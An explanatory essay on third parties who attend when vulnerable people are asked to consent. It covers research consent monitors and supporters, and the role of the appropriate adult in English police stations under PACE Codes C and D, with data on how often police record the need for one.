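# Independent third parties present when vulnerable people are asked to consent

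## What a third party is meant to add to a consent

Police officers, doctors and researchers often need a person's agreement before they may go ahead, for example when a suspect gives up the right to a lawyer, a patient accepts an operation or a healthy person offers a kidney to a relative. If the person is a child, has a learning disability or a mental illness, or depends on whoever is asking, some institutions require somebody else to be present or to speak with the person first. In England and Wales the police must call an appropriate adult to support a child or vulnerable adult whom they detain or interview as a suspect. In some medical studies a consent monitor watches the researcher ask for consent and judges whether the consent is sound. Both are third parties, meaning people who are there to protect the person asked and who are neither that person nor the asker (the person, institution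 or AI system that wants the consent).

### The conditions of valid consent

Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone, such as cutting into his body, but only if the consent is valid. Nir Eyal (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, describes valid consent as sufficiently capacitated, informed and voluntary. Since "informed" covers both what the asker discloses and what the person understands, these can be counted as four conditions: capacity, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness.

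Capacity is the ability to make the decision at hand. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person is unable to decide if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Retaining it for a short time can be enough, and someone who can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures counts as able to understand. Section 1 adds a presumption that people have capacity. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed, and an unwise choice does not by itself prove incapacity. Capacity therefore depends partly on the help available, so a third party can affect whether a person has it. A man who is lost in a twelve-page information sheet may understand it well enough to decide when his sister goes through it with him.

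The asker is responsible for disclosure. Eyal lists three legal standards for how much the asker must tell: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would find pertinent, or what this particular person would find pertinent given his own values. A third party with medical knowledge can notice if the asker leaves out a risk. One who knows the person can point out, for example, that he is terrified of needles, which matters most under the third standard.

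Understanding is how well the person grasps what the asker proposes, and researchers usually measure it with a quiz. People often understand less than they were told. Many who join trials overestimate the benefit to themselves because they mistake the study for treatment, an error called the therapeutic misconception. Philosophers disagree about whether such consent is valid. Some of those Eyal discusses think an investigator has done enough by giving people a fair opportunity to understand, while others think a person who has not understood has not authorised anything. If a fair opportunity is enough, a third party only needs to check the asker's conduct. On the stricter view, someone has to find out what the person has understood.

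A decision is voluntary to the extent that it is free of pressure or manipulation by others. According to Eyal, most philosophers define coercion as threatening that a person will be much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be, if she refuses. The more common difficulty involves no threat. A practitioner asks her own patient to join a study she runs, and he fears that his care will suffer if he declines. Many people regard such consent as involuntary even when the practitioner did nothing to cause the fear, because her power over his care makes the fear reasonable. A third party may be able to ease that fear, but can do much less for a poor man whose only route to a life-saving drug is a risky trial. It is disputed whether his consent is involuntary, but talking to a third party will not give him another way to get the drug.

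A person may understand a study well and still not consent freely. Dekking, van der Graaf and van Delden (2014), in *Strengths and weaknesses of guideline approaches to safeguard voluntary informed consent*, discuss an HIV trial in Haiti in which Horwitz and colleagues tried to separate understanding from voluntariness. The participants showed good understanding of the study, including that it was voluntary, but 11% gave answers that suggested involuntary consent, such as that a "volunteer" is someone who makes an irreversible commitment to stay. That answer looks as much like a misunderstanding of the word as a sign of pressure, so the results do not cleanly separate the two. Still, a good score on a comprehension quiz does not show that a person felt free to refuse.

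### Vulnerability

Institutions mostly reserve third parties for people they call vulnerable, but research policies often leave that word undefined. Bracken-Roche, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics*, examined eleven major policies and found an explicit definition in three. Grigis, Beretta and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, reviewed 79 policy documents and found that they tend to name vulnerable groups instead, such as children, prisoners, pregnant women and people with mental disabilities. Critics of this "labelling approach" prefer to analyse the source of the vulnerability, which may be an impaired ability to give free and informed consent, a higher probability of harm, or unequal conditions and opportunities. According to Grigis and colleagues, ethics boards (the committees that must approve research on people,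 called institutional review boards in the United States) still tend to use group labels because they are simpler to apply.

The most important distinction when designing a third party's role is between vulnerability that comes from lasting traits, such as age, learning disability or long-term mental illness, and vulnerability that comes from a situation. Detention or dependence on a doctor can make almost anyone vulnerable, including a barrister in a police cell or a professor whose oncologist is recruiting for a trial. International guidelines from 2002, which Bracken-Roche and colleagues quote, include both kinds. They list a lack of capability to consent alongside a lack of other ways to get medical care and a junior position in a hierarchy. The philosopher Florencia Luna describes layers of vulnerability, which arise when a person's characteristics interact with their circumstances and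 which can add to one another.

Traits such as a learning disability mainly threaten capacity and understanding, which a better explanation can do much to improve. A person's situation mainly threatens voluntariness, and explaining a trial more clearly to a frightened patient doesn't make him any less dependent on his doctor. The distinction is rough, since a person with a learning disability may also be unusually anxious to please.

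### Five jobs

A third party may explain the request to the person being asked, watch the asker, support the person in refusing, block the request, or certify afterwards that the consent was sound. An institution can assign any of these jobs without the others.

For example, a man of forty with a mild learning disability has seen the same neurologist about his epilepsy for ten years, and she asks him to join a trial she is running of a new drug. His disability makes the information hard to understand, and being her longtime patient makes it hard to refuse.

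A third party who explains tells the man, in words he can understand, that a computer will decide which pill he gets, that he will have extra blood tests, and that he can stop whenever he likes. The third party can then check that he has understood by asking him to describe the study back. The Health Research Authority (HRA) suggests this check to researchers in the United Kingdom in *Applying a proportionate approach to seeking and evidencing informed consent* (2026). Explaining takes some knowledge of medicine, which a friend or relative may lack.

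The third party watches the neurologist, noting whether she mentions the side effects, hurries, or lets slip how pleased she would be if the man agreed. This can be worth doing even if he learns nothing from it, because a doctor may ask more carefully in front of a witness.

Suppose he then goes quiet and says he doesn't like blood tests. The third party supports a refusal by asking whether he wants to say no, telling him that he may, and staying with him while he says it. Under the HRA guidance, people who decline should hear at that moment that their care will not suffer. This support can only help so far because, as Dekking and colleagues point out, a doctor who both treats the patient and runs the study will always learn the patient's decision, whoever takes the answer, and some patients may agree for that reason alone.

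Suppose a man agrees to join a neurologist's study, and the third party believes he only wants to please her. If the third party has the power to block, they can stop the enrolment or make the consent invalid. If not, they can advise the neurologist to wait or can complain to the ethics board, but she may go ahead in the meantime.

Finally, the third party certifies the consent by signing a statement that the man understood and chose freely. This protects him only if the signer would sometimes refuse. The signature also protects the neurologist, because a countersigned consent is harder to challenge later. A careless signature could therefore leave the man worse off than if no third party had signed.

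Actual roles combine these jobs unevenly. In 1978 the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects recommended that, where an investigator is also responsible for the subjects' care, an ethics board might require "a neutral person" to be present to explain the research or to observe. The Commission added that this person might judge whether continued participation was advisable, receive complaints and take grievances to the board. The neutral person could therefore report problems but had no clear power to block. A research nurse who seeks consent in place of the doctor explains the research and collects the signature, but she is badly placed to watch the asker because she often works for them. Dekking and colleagues note that her employment may depend on recruiting enough patients, and that she usually helps to care for those patients, so they may come to depend on her too.

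The same paper also notes an odd difference between the guidelines it reviewed. Guidelines for people who lack capacity often require an advocate to consider the person's interests and preferences. Those for patients who depend on their doctor describe a counsellor who supplies details and answers questions, but don't explicitly mention the patient's interests. The paper proposes, as an idea for researchers to test, a trained counsellor from another department who attends at the patient's request and considers the patient's goals and values.

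### Two errors

A third party can let an unsound consent through or block a sound one. In the neurologist's office, the first error happens if the man signs because he is afraid and the third party sees nothing wrong. The second happens if he has understood the trial and wants to help other people with epilepsy, but loses his place because the third party cannot believe that someone like him means it.

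Obstruction attracts less alarm, but it is not rare. McDonald, Olick and colleagues (2026), in *Adults with Intellectual Disability and Consent to Precision Medicine Research*, report a consistent pattern of over-exclusion. All of Us, a very large American health study, began enrolling in 2018 but does not yet intentionally enrol adults with intellectual disability (the American term for learning disability). Many of these adults want to take part in research and to make the decision themselves. McDonald and colleagues also describe a double standard, in which researchers tend to accept other adults' decisions whatever their level of understanding, even though many of those adults understand parts of their studies poorly. A third party who holds the man with epilepsy to a standard that most trial participants would fail is obstructing him, even if they mean well.

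Whether it is worse to accept an invalid consent or to turn away a willing person depends on the request. Eyal argues that the case for strict consent procedures is stronger when the intervention is riskier, when it affects a person's life more and when the practitioner has greater conflicts of interest. It makes sense to risk turning away some willing people when the request is to take an untried drug, but very little sense when it is to fill in a short questionnaire.

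Consent rates alone cannot show which error a third party is making. Suppose researchers invite 100 people to join a trial and 70 agree, 50 of them soundly and 20 out of fear or confusion. The hospital then brings in third parties, and 55 of the next 100 people, who are otherwise just like the first, agree. The third parties may have stopped 15 unsound consents, or they may have put off 15 people who knew their own minds. An unchanged rate would also be ambiguous, because third parties could have stopped ten unsound consents and reassured ten people who would otherwise have refused out of a mistaken fear. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what people understood, how much pressure they report having felt (their perceived coercion), and what the asker said.

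### Supporting a decision and making it

A guardian decides in the person's place, and so is not a third party in this sense. In the United States, a court can appoint a guardian to make all or some decisions for an adult it finds incompetent. McDonald and colleagues report that guardianship orders rarely mention research, and that researchers may still assume the guardian decides everything. For drug trials in the United Kingdom, a legal representative gives or withholds consent if the man with epilepsy cannot. For other studies in England and Wales, researchers seek advice from a "consultee" instead. In both cases, under the HRA guidance, the man should still receive as much information as he can follow.

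McDonald and colleagues instead favour supported decision-making. The person chooses a supporter, who helps him understand the information, reach a decision and communicate it. He makes the decision himself and can dismiss the supporter at any time. McDonald and colleagues count 39 American states that now recognise the practice in some form. In Maryland, even a person under guardianship may make a supported decision-making agreement.

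A guardian and a third party with power to block can both override a person's consent, but only the guardian can give consent on the person's behalf when the person has not given it.

Supporters can also apply pressure, perhaps without meaning to. A brother who helps someone decide whether to join a genetic study has a stake in the decision, because he may learn about his own genes from the result. McDonald and colleagues therefore advise researchers to speak with the person alone as well, to make sure the choice is their own. In the neurologist's trial, that conversation would leave the man alone with her again, unless someone independent of both her and his supporter held it.

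## What an appropriate adult may do in an English police station

The role of appropriate adult grew out of a miscarriage of justice. In the 1970s three young suspects made false confessions to police, and a court convicted them of offences connected with the death of a Londoner, Maxwell Confait. The eldest was 18 and, in the language of the day, "mentally subnormal". Of the others, aged 14 and 15, one had educational difficulties and the other spoke English as a second language.

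Police questioning at that time followed the Judges' Rules, guidance dating from 1912. If officers broke the Rules, a judge could exclude the evidence. Dehaghani (2021) recounts in *Interpreting and Reframing the Appropriate Adult Safeguard* that an inquiry into the Confait case found the Rules inadequate for vulnerable suspects, and a Royal Commission then reviewed criminal procedure. As a result, Parliament passed the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE), which took effect in 1986.

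Most of the rules about appropriate adults are in Codes of Practice issued under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE). Code C, *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* (2023), covers detention and questioning. Code D, the Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) – Code D* (2023), covers identification, including body samples. Both have applied since 20 December 2023. The Codes have less force than the Act. According to Dehaghani, an officer who fails to call an appropriate adult faces no civil or criminal sanction. Children have firmer protection, because the Crime and Disorder Act 1998 requires local youth offending teams to attend when, for example, no family member can. No statute creates an equivalent duty for vulnerable adults.

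### From the custody desk to the interview room

Suppose police arrest Sean, who is 22 and has a learning disability, on suspicion of burglary. The custody officer must decide whether he is vulnerable. Under Code C, he is vulnerable if a mental health condition or mental disorder means he may struggle to understand or communicate about what is happening, or does not seem to grasp the significance of questions and his replies. He is also vulnerable if it makes him seem particularly prone to confusion, to incriminating himself unintentionally, or to agreeing with whatever people suggest. If the officer has any reason to suspect this, they must treat Sean as vulnerable unless clear evidence dispels the suspicion. Being drunk does not by itself make a suspect vulnerable. A suspect under 18 always needs an appropriate adult.

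If Sean's custody officer applies this test properly, the officer tells him that he needs an appropriate adult and why, and that he can talk to that person in private at any time. The officer must then get an appropriate adult to the station, in this case a trained volunteer.

A vulnerable suspect has probably heard his rights once before the appropriate adult arrives. He can have free legal advice, have someone told of his arrest, and read the police Codes of Practice. The custody officer must repeat these rights in front of the appropriate adult and give her a copy of the written notice. In case the suspect agreed the first time without understanding, she can ask him what he thinks a solicitor is for. She may also read his whole custody record, including the grounds for holding him. If she is available when a senior officer reviews his detention, she can argue for his release.

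The caution comes next. It begins "You do not have to say anything" and then warns Sean that silence now may harm his defence later. The second half is hard to follow even for people without a learning disability. If an officer has cautioned Sean before the volunteer arrives, someone must repeat the caution in her presence. Police can also give a special warning to suspects who won't account for, say, an object found in their pocket, after which a court may draw conclusions from their silence. They may not give Sean that warning unless the volunteer is there.

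If police are detaining Sean in order to interview him, they do not need his consent to the interview. He may refuse to answer questions, but the police may still ask them, and if he won't leave his cell the custody officer can have the interview held there. The volunteer is therefore protecting a series of smaller decisions about whether to answer each question. If the police had instead invited Sean to a voluntary interview without arresting him, they would need his informed agreement, and would have to seek and obtain it in the appropriate adult's presence. For a child, a parent or guardian would have to agree as well.

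Police may not interview Sean, or ask him to sign a statement, without an appropriate adult, except in an emergency. At a police station, this exception applies only if a superintendent believes that waiting would lead to harm such as injury to someone, the loss of evidence or a warning to other suspects, and is satisfied that the interview won't significantly harm Sean. Questioning must stop once the police have learned enough to avert the danger.

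Paragraph 11.17 of Code C requires the police to tell the volunteer, when the interview begins, that she is "not expected to act simply as an observer". Her duties are to advise Sean, to "observe whether the interview is being conducted properly and fairly", and to "facilitate communication". She therefore has three of the jobs a third party can do, which are explaining, watching the asker and supporting the person asked. Code C nearly gives her a fourth, certifying, because the police must give her the chance to read and sign any written record of the interview.

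If a detective asks Sean whether he would "dispute being in the vicinity", the volunteer can ask for plainer words or explain the phrase herself. She can also help him put his answer together, but she may not answer for him or hand him written replies.

If the appropriate adult thinks the police are treating Sean unfairly, she should tell an officer of at least the rank of inspector. The interviewer must note any complaint made on Sean's behalf and inform the custody officer. But she has no power to veto or end the interview.

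The police can, however, remove the appropriate adult. An interviewer who believes the adult is preventing proper questions must stop the interview and consult a senior officer, who reminds the adult of the limits of her role and hears her side. If that officer excludes her, the police must normally find another appropriate adult before they question Sean further.

A solicitor faces a similar rule but has much clearer protection. Code C's guidance lets a solicitor challenge an improper question or advise a client not to reply, even if this weakens the prosecution's case. The equivalent note for appropriate adults mentions only helping the suspect to understand and answer. Dehaghani notes that Code C does not define unreasonable obstruction, and worries that police could treat a reminder about the right to silence as obstructive. That would be a strange reading, since the role explicitly includes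 respecting the suspect's right to say nothing. Still, a volunteer may well keep quiet if they are unsure what is allowed and have to work with the same officers again.

### Declining a lawyer

Before any of this, Sean has to decide whether he wants a solicitor. He says he doesn't, which is probably the most important waiver he will make that day. He wants to go home and thinks a lawyer will make everything take longer.

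Code C forbids police officers to try to dissuade a detainee from getting legal advice. They also may not suggest that he might be released sooner without it, except in answer to a direct question. If he declines to see a solicitor in person, the officer should tell him that he can speak to one by telephone. If he still declines, the officer should ask why and record any reason he gives, but should not press him for one.

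The volunteer has to consider whether Sean needs legal advice. If she thinks a solicitor would be in his best interests, she can ask for one even though he has said no, and the police must then act without delay, as if he had asked. But nobody can force him to see the solicitor if he is "adamant" that he doesn't want to.

The appropriate adult can reopen Sean's waiver by having a solicitor come to the station, but she cannot overturn it. Even so, this power may be valuable. When Sean first refused, he was choosing between a lawyer he had never met and getting home early. Once the solicitor arrives, most of the waiting is over and Sean can see who would be advising him. If he refuses again, it is more likely to be because he doesn't want a lawyer. He also remains free to make an unwise choice, which the Mental Capacity Act treats as compatible with having capacity.

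If Sean had said yes at the start, the police should have acted on his request without waiting for the volunteer to arrive. Waiting would have delayed the advice that the safeguard was meant to help him get.

### Samples, searches and charge

Code D contains the strictest rule about consent. Where a procedure under the Code requires consent, a vulnerable person's consent "is only valid if given in the presence of the appropriate adult". The police must also give the vulnerable person the relevant information in front of the adult, and repeat it if they gave it before the adult arrived. If a child is 14 or over, both the child and a parent or guardian must consent, while for a younger child the parent's or guardian's consent is enough.

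On the wording of Code D, a vulnerable person's consent is valid only if an appropriate adult is present, but the adult does not have to agree with it. Suppose the police want a blood sample from Sean, a vulnerable suspect whose appropriate adult is a volunteer. Blood is an intimate sample, as are urine and dental impressions, so an inspector must authorise the request and Sean must consent in writing. The volunteer may think he should refuse and can tell him so, but if he signs in front of her anyway, his consent meets the rule. She could prevent valid consent only by leaving, and the police could then presumably call somebody else.

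Her help matters because refusing an intimate sample without good cause may harm Sean's case at trial. The police must warn him of this before they ask for the sample, and a person who tends to agree with others could easily hear the warning as an order. Since he is in custody, they must also remind him about free legal advice if he has no lawyer, which gives the volunteer another chance to suggest getting one.

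The police don't need consent for many other samples. If they have arrested Sean for a recordable offence (broadly, one that goes on the national police record), they can normally take a first swab from inside his mouth without his agreement, and may use reasonable force. The volunteer can't help him refuse, but she should still be present, and can explain what is happening and watch how the police take the swab.

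Code C contains a few similar rules. A vulnerable adult's consent to a video link for certain decisions about extending detention is valid only if the appropriate adult is present both when the link is explained and when he consents. The same applies when police seek consent to an X-ray or ultrasound scan because they suspect that someone has swallowed drugs intended for supply. Strip searches do not require consent, but an appropriate adult of the suspect's own sex must attend unless the suspect asks for a particular person of the opposite sex, or the search is urgent because of a risk of serious harm. The rules on strip searches may change soon, at least for children. The campaign group StopWatch UK (2026) reported in *September 2026* that the Home Office was starting to plan an update.

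Finally, the police may charge Sean. If the volunteer is still at the station, they must charge him in her presence and should give her a copy of the written notice. If she has gone home, they cannot keep him locked up just to wait for her. They should normally release him on bail to come back when she can be there. If they charge him without her, they have to repeat the procedure when she arrives, unless they have already released him.

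### Who may serve

Under Code C, the appropriate adult for a vulnerable adult should be a relative, guardian or carer, or someone experienced in dealing with vulnerable people. If neither is available, any other responsible adult may serve. For a child, the police should look first to a parent, a guardian or a local authority social worker.

Police officers and police employees cannot serve as appropriate adults, on duty or off, and neither can anyone under a chief officer's direction or working for the force under contract. Involvement in the case can also rule someone out. Sean's brother should not act for him if the police suspect the brother too, or if the brother was the victim or a witness. Nor should he act if Sean has already admitted the burglary to him, since he would then have evidence against the person he is meant to support. A solicitor who is at the station as a solicitor may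 not also serve as the appropriate adult.

Under the guidance, somebody trained or experienced may be a more satisfactory appropriate adult than a relative, but the police should respect the suspect's preference where practicable. If Sean wants his mother, she should normally be his appropriate adult.

Legal advice is the solicitor's job, whoever serves as the appropriate adult. The word "advise" in paragraph 11.17 can be misleading on this point. The volunteer can tell Sean what a solicitor does and urge him to see one. If he asks whether he would be better off admitting the burglary, she should get him a lawyer.

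### Private, but not privileged

Sean can talk to the volunteer in private and may reasonably assume that she will keep what he tells her to herself, but their conversation is not legally privileged. A court cannot normally make a solicitor reveal what a suspect said when seeking legal advice, but Dehaghani notes that it could compel an appropriate adult to give evidence against the suspect. Janet Leach, who had been appropriate adult to the murderer Fred West, gave evidence at his wife Rosemary's trial in 1995 about what he had told her.

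For this reason Sean must always have the chance to see his solicitor without the volunteer. According to Dehaghani, her presence at a consultation does not destroy the privilege. But the privilege does not cover her, so a cautious solicitor may prefer to talk to Sean alone. The volunteer may then not learn what the solicitor advised. If Sean has agreed to stay silent and starts to look lost in the interview, she might encourage him to answer, thinking this helps him. To be useful, she has to find out whether there is a plan for the interview, but without learning what Sean did.

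### When police interview a suspect without one

If the police question Sean alone and he confesses, his main remedy is to ask the trial judge to exclude the confession under section 76 or section 78 of PACE. Section 76 applies only to confessions. The judge must exclude one unless the prosecution proves that the police did not obtain it by oppression, or through something said or done that was likely to make it unreliable. Under section 78, the judge may exclude any prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair.

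A breach of Code C does not automatically exclude a confession. Police Professional's *The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* cites a 1992 decision, *R v Kenny*, for the rule that a judge who considers a breach relevant must take it into account. The judge must still decide its effect, and the absence of an appropriate adult matters only so far as it made the confession unreliable or its use unfair.

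In *Lewis*, a case that Dehaghani discusses, the police took a confession with no appropriate adult present. The court accepted this but was not convinced that the adult's absence cast doubt on the confession's reliability, and it thought section 78 had little relevance. It also considered section 77, which requires a judge to warn the jury to take special care if the case depends largely on a confession that a "mentally handicapped" person made without an independent person present. The court was not persuaded that Lewis's conviction rested wholly or mainly on the confession, and it held that a solicitor could count as the independent person.

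Dehaghani objects that courts have used section 77 to justify admitting confessions, although it covers fewer people and offers only a warning. Code C bars a solicitor who is acting for a suspect from also being the suspect's appropriate adult, because the two roles differ, yet under *Lewis* a solicitor's presence can make up for the absence of an appropriate adult, at least for section 77. The case law is inconsistent, as Dehaghani says, but a suspect generally has to show more than a breach of the rule to have a confession excluded.

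Exclusion also requires a trial. If Sean confesses alone and then pleads guilty because he has confessed, no jury will hear the evidence and the judge may never have to rule on it. Exclusion is therefore least useful to people who readily go along with what they are told. Dehaghani argues that, as fewer cases reach court, the police station is in effect becoming the place of trial.

### Reliable evidence or effective participation

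These remedies point to a disagreement about whether the appropriate adult is there to make the evidence reliable or to enable the suspect to take an effective part in what is happening to him. This includes understanding his rights and being able to use them.

Suppose that Sean did commit the burglary and confesses accurately, without realising that he could have stayed silent, while the volunteer sits beside him and says nothing. She has failed if her purpose is to help him participate, but not if it is to secure reliable evidence. Her presence may even make the confession harder to challenge.

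Dehaghani argues that the role works mainly in the first way and ought to work in the second. The history supports her description of how it works. Confait was a case about bad evidence, and the remedies in PACE concern evidence. Until 2018, Code C justified protecting vulnerable suspects by the risk that they would give unreliable information. When custody officers decide whether to call an appropriate adult, they too think mainly about whether someone might later question the evidence. A force that reasons this way only needs the adult to be present, even if she is no more use to Sean than "wallpaper".

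The July 2018 changes to Code C moved its text towards participation. They widened the definition of vulnerability to include difficulty in understanding and exercising rights, and gave the appropriate adult an explicit role in protecting those rights, including the right to silence.

Dehaghani would go further and base the role on human rights law. For adults, the main source would be the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires states to support disabled people in exercising their legal capacity and to adapt legal proceedings, including investigations, so that they can take part. This is close to the supported decision-making that McDonald and colleagues favour in research. For children, Dehaghani would draw on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which puts the child's best interests first. Adults and children would have separate safeguards.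 At present, the same role has to serve a boy of 12 and a man of 50 with schizophrenia, and among adults, custody officers have tended to reserve it for those who seem childlike.

Dehaghani concedes that the disability convention does not fit perfectly. Some suspects are vulnerable without being disabled, for instance after a bereavement, and the convention does not settle who should decide that a suspect needs help. If the police still decide, the problem of independence remains.

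Pierpoint, whose research Dehaghani reviews, studied volunteers who acted as appropriate adults for young suspects and argued that welfare should be central to the role. The volunteers made sure that suspects had food and rest, and checked that they understood the caution. Some also tried to discourage future offending. This is risky because an appropriate adult who assumes the suspect is guilty may nudge him towards confessing.

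Reliable evidence protects suspects too, as a defender of the evidential view can point out, because a false confession is about the worst result a police interview can have. But it does not help a suspect who confesses truthfully without knowing that he had a choice. The duties now in Code C also cover that suspect, but they are hard to enforce. A court can exclude a confession that it finds unreliable or unfair to use, but Sean has no separate remedy for being interviewed without understanding what was happening.

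## Whether the appropriate adult is called, and when

Sean gets an appropriate adult only if a custody officer first decides that he is vulnerable. That officer is not investigating the burglary but works for the same force as the detectives who want to question Sean, so the police themselves decide whether a third party will be present. At a voluntary interview, there is no custody officer to make that decision independently of the investigation.

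### How often police record a need

*There to Help 3* (Bath and Dehaghani, 2020) used freedom of information requests to find how often police in England and Wales recorded that an adult suspect needed an appropriate adult. In the year to March 2019, forces detained adults about 831,000 times and recorded a need in 6.2% of detentions. They also held an estimated 153,000 voluntary interviews with adults and recorded a need in 3.5% of them. The percentages come only from the forces that could supply the data, 36 for detentions and 13 for voluntary interviews. If the other forces had the same rates, police recorded a need about 57,000 times that year.

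The rate for detentions ranged from 0.09% in Warwickshire to 25.2% in Sussex. Suspects in Sussex cannot be 280 times as likely to be vulnerable, so much of the difference must come from how the police decide or what they write down. Some of it is certainly poor record-keeping. Two forces had lost confidence in their earlier figures after finding that staff left the relevant optional field blank in about 95% of cases. A force with a very low rate may therefore be calling some appropriate adults without recording it.

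To estimate how many vulnerable suspects the police miss, Bath and Dehaghani used a figure from McKinnon and Grubin, who conducted clinical interviews with adults in police custody and found that 39% had a mental disorder. Applying that rate to about 985,000 detentions and voluntary interviews gives about 384,000. Bath and Dehaghani describe all 384,000 as unrecorded, but this is the total expected need, including the 57,000 cases that police recorded. Subtracting those leaves about 327,000, the figure in Cardiff University's *Vulnerable adults in police custody missing out on vital support, research shows* (2020). On this estimate, police recorded about 15% of the need.

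The estimate assumes that everyone with a mental disorder needs an appropriate adult. Until the end of July 2018 Code C required almost that, because any suspected mental disorder was enough. Since then the officer has also had to consider the condition's effects, so a man whose depression is well controlled may not qualify. But the officer still needs only a suspicion, and some people who struggle badly in an interview have no diagnosis. McKinnon and Grubin studied people in custody, and nobody knows whether those who attend voluntary interviews are similar.

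The true share could therefore be well below 39%. McKinnon and Grubin also reported a figure of 25.6%, which counted only adults who had psychosis, major depression or an intellectual disability, or who lacked the capacity to consent to the research questionnaire. Earlier reports in the *There to Help* series assumed 22%. The table also includes a deliberately low figure of 10%.

| Share of suspects assumed to need an appropriate adult | Expected cases | Unrecorded cases | Share recorded |
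|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 384,000 | 327,000 | 15% |
| 25.6% | 252,000 | 195,000 | 23% |
| 22% | 217,000 | 160,000 | 26% |
| 10% | 98,000 | 42,000 | 58% |

If the police recorded every suspect who needed an appropriate adult, then fewer than 6% of suspects needed one. That is hard to believe when a quarter of people in custody have a serious condition or cannot consent to a questionnaire.

Other evidence does not depend on any assumed share. In most of England, National Health Service liaison and diversion teams look for people in custody who have mental health problems, learning disabilities or other difficulties. In 2018/19 they worked with adults in 68,581 cases, and an appropriate adult was involved in 19% of them. Many of the other cases may not have needed one, since the teams also help people whose main problem is drugs or alcohol. That explanation is less convincing for cases involving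 a learning disability. The percentages that Bath and Dehaghani report imply roughly 1,700 such cases with an appropriate adult and 1,100 without. A man like Sean, if known to have a learning disability, could therefore have something like a two in five chance of facing the police without an appropriate adult.

### How custody officers decide

For *He's Just Not That Vulnerable* (2016), Dehaghani watched officers book suspects into one large English custody suite between November 2014 and January 2015, then interviewed 15 custody officers. The officers worked under the older Code.

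Booking in includes a risk assessment, in which the officer asks about illness, mental health and self-harm. Most of the officers found this a useful start, though they doubted that everyone answered frankly. They also looked at earlier custody records, asked about medication and watched for odd behaviour. All but one said they would consult the suite's healthcare professional, who might not have a background in mental health.

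Officers often set this information aside after gathering it. Eight of the 15 said that depression alone was not enough to call an appropriate adult, and three of those eight attributed depression to boredom or the suspect's way of life, or thought people used the word too freely. Ten said schizophrenia alone was not enough, unless the person was having an episode or seemed unwell in some other way. Officers cared most about whether the suspect could follow what was happening. A suspect who took his medication and "presented well" seemed normal to them.

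In one case Dehaghani observed, a man arrested on suspicion of criminal damage said that he felt anxious, had fits at night, was in contact with disability services and had bipolar disorder. The custody officer discussed him with the healthcare professional, who was happy to do without an appropriate adult if the officer was, and nobody called one. Under the Code then in force, his bipolar disorder should have been enough to require one, unless there was clear evidence against it.

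The officers' test is partly reasonable, and the 2018 Code moved towards it by focusing on the effect a condition has. But the test misses people who understand the questions and would still say almost anything to go home. A custody officer learns little from a ten-minute chat at a desk about how an articulate, medicated man will cope after eight hours in a cell.

### Knowledge, supply and reluctance

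Several custody officers told Dehaghani that they did not know enough about mental health. Research that Bath and Dehaghani cite found that police risk assessments pick up between 52% and 63% of people with mental health problems and learning disabilities. These missed cases cannot explain the whole shortfall. If 39% of suspects have a disorder and officers notice a little over half of them, they should record a need in at least 20% of detentions, but they recorded it in only 6%.

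Clearer rules might help. One officer told Dehaghani that anyone on the autistic spectrum would get an appropriate adult, however mild the condition, because "our rule book says" so. The recorded rate in custody hardly changed after the Home Office rewrote the definition of vulnerability in July 2018, but this was a poor test of clarity because the new definition was also narrower in one respect and required more judgement.

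The supply of appropriate adults, which no statute guarantees for vulnerable adults, has a more visible effect on whether one is called. The first *There to Help* report found that police were about five times more likely to identify a vulnerable adult and secure an appropriate adult where an organised scheme existed. Northern Ireland, which has a single centrally funded service with paid workers, recorded a need for an appropriate adult in 10.6% of adult detentions in 2018/19. It had also kept the older, broader definition of who needs one, so supply may not be the only reason for that rate.

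Sussex is the most informative case. Courts there had failed to convict a couple of suspects with depression because police had interviewed them without an appropriate adult. The force responded by calling one for everyone with depression, anxiety or any other vulnerability, and stationed appropriate adults in most of its custody suites. It recorded a need for an appropriate adult in nearly 39% of detentions in April 2018, but in less than 13% by March 2019.

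The recorded rate began to fall before the new Code took effect, apparently because officers knew it was coming. Sussex Police then gave officers a flowchart that ruled out anyone without a clinically recognised condition, which is a stricter test than the Code's. On 1 November the force stopped stationing appropriate adults in custody suites because it could not afford them, and went back to calling them out. Within a month the rate dropped from about 25% to about 15%, although the people arrested in November were presumably much like those arrested in October.

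Bath and Dehaghani suggest that the peak in Sussex may show the true level of need, because it is close to the 39% from clinical interviews. But a force that calls an appropriate adult for everyone who reports anxiety or depression will get a figure close to the prevalence of mental disorder, whether or not all of those people need one. The arrangement also went against Code C's bar on using people under contract to the police as appropriate adults, and an appropriate adult who spends every day in the custody suite may come to see things as the officers do.

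Some officers were also reluctant to call an appropriate adult because they did not believe what suspects told them. One said of people who reported anxiety and depression that they were "just struggling with life like most people do". In later research that Bath and Dehaghani summarise, Dehaghani found that officers were less likely to call an appropriate adult if the offence was minor or if a solicitor would be present. They were more likely to call one in cases of murder or rape, or when a solicitor insisted. These factors have less to do with whether the suspect needs help than with whether a court will later examine the interview. Sean is suspected of an ordinary burglary and has declined a solicitor, so he has no lawyer to insist on an appropriate adult.

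Courts sometimes admit evidence from interviews held without an appropriate adult, which gives officers less reason to make sure one is called. In *R v Law-Thompson*, which Dehaghani discusses, police interviewed a young man with Asperger's syndrome and an IQ of 150 about the attempted murder of his mother. He had a solicitor but no appropriate adult. The Court of Appeal saw no difficulty with his understanding and let the evidence stand.

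Officers' reluctance to call an appropriate adult is hard to separate from the shortage of them, because an officer who expects to wait five hours for a volunteer has a reason to conclude that the suspect is fine. Still, the evidence suggests that much of the problem would remain even if officers were trained to recognise mental illness. In Sussex, officers called appropriate adults more often when omitting one became risky and calling one became easy, and less often when calling one became less convenient again.

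### Children get one, but late

For a suspect under 18, the officer only has to judge age. This rule works much like the automatic referral to an advocate that some detained psychiatric patients receive, and it means that an appropriate adult is almost always called. In a sample of more than 51,000 custody records from eight forces in England and Wales, covering two months in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, 3,722 records were children's, and 99% of the children had an appropriate adult.

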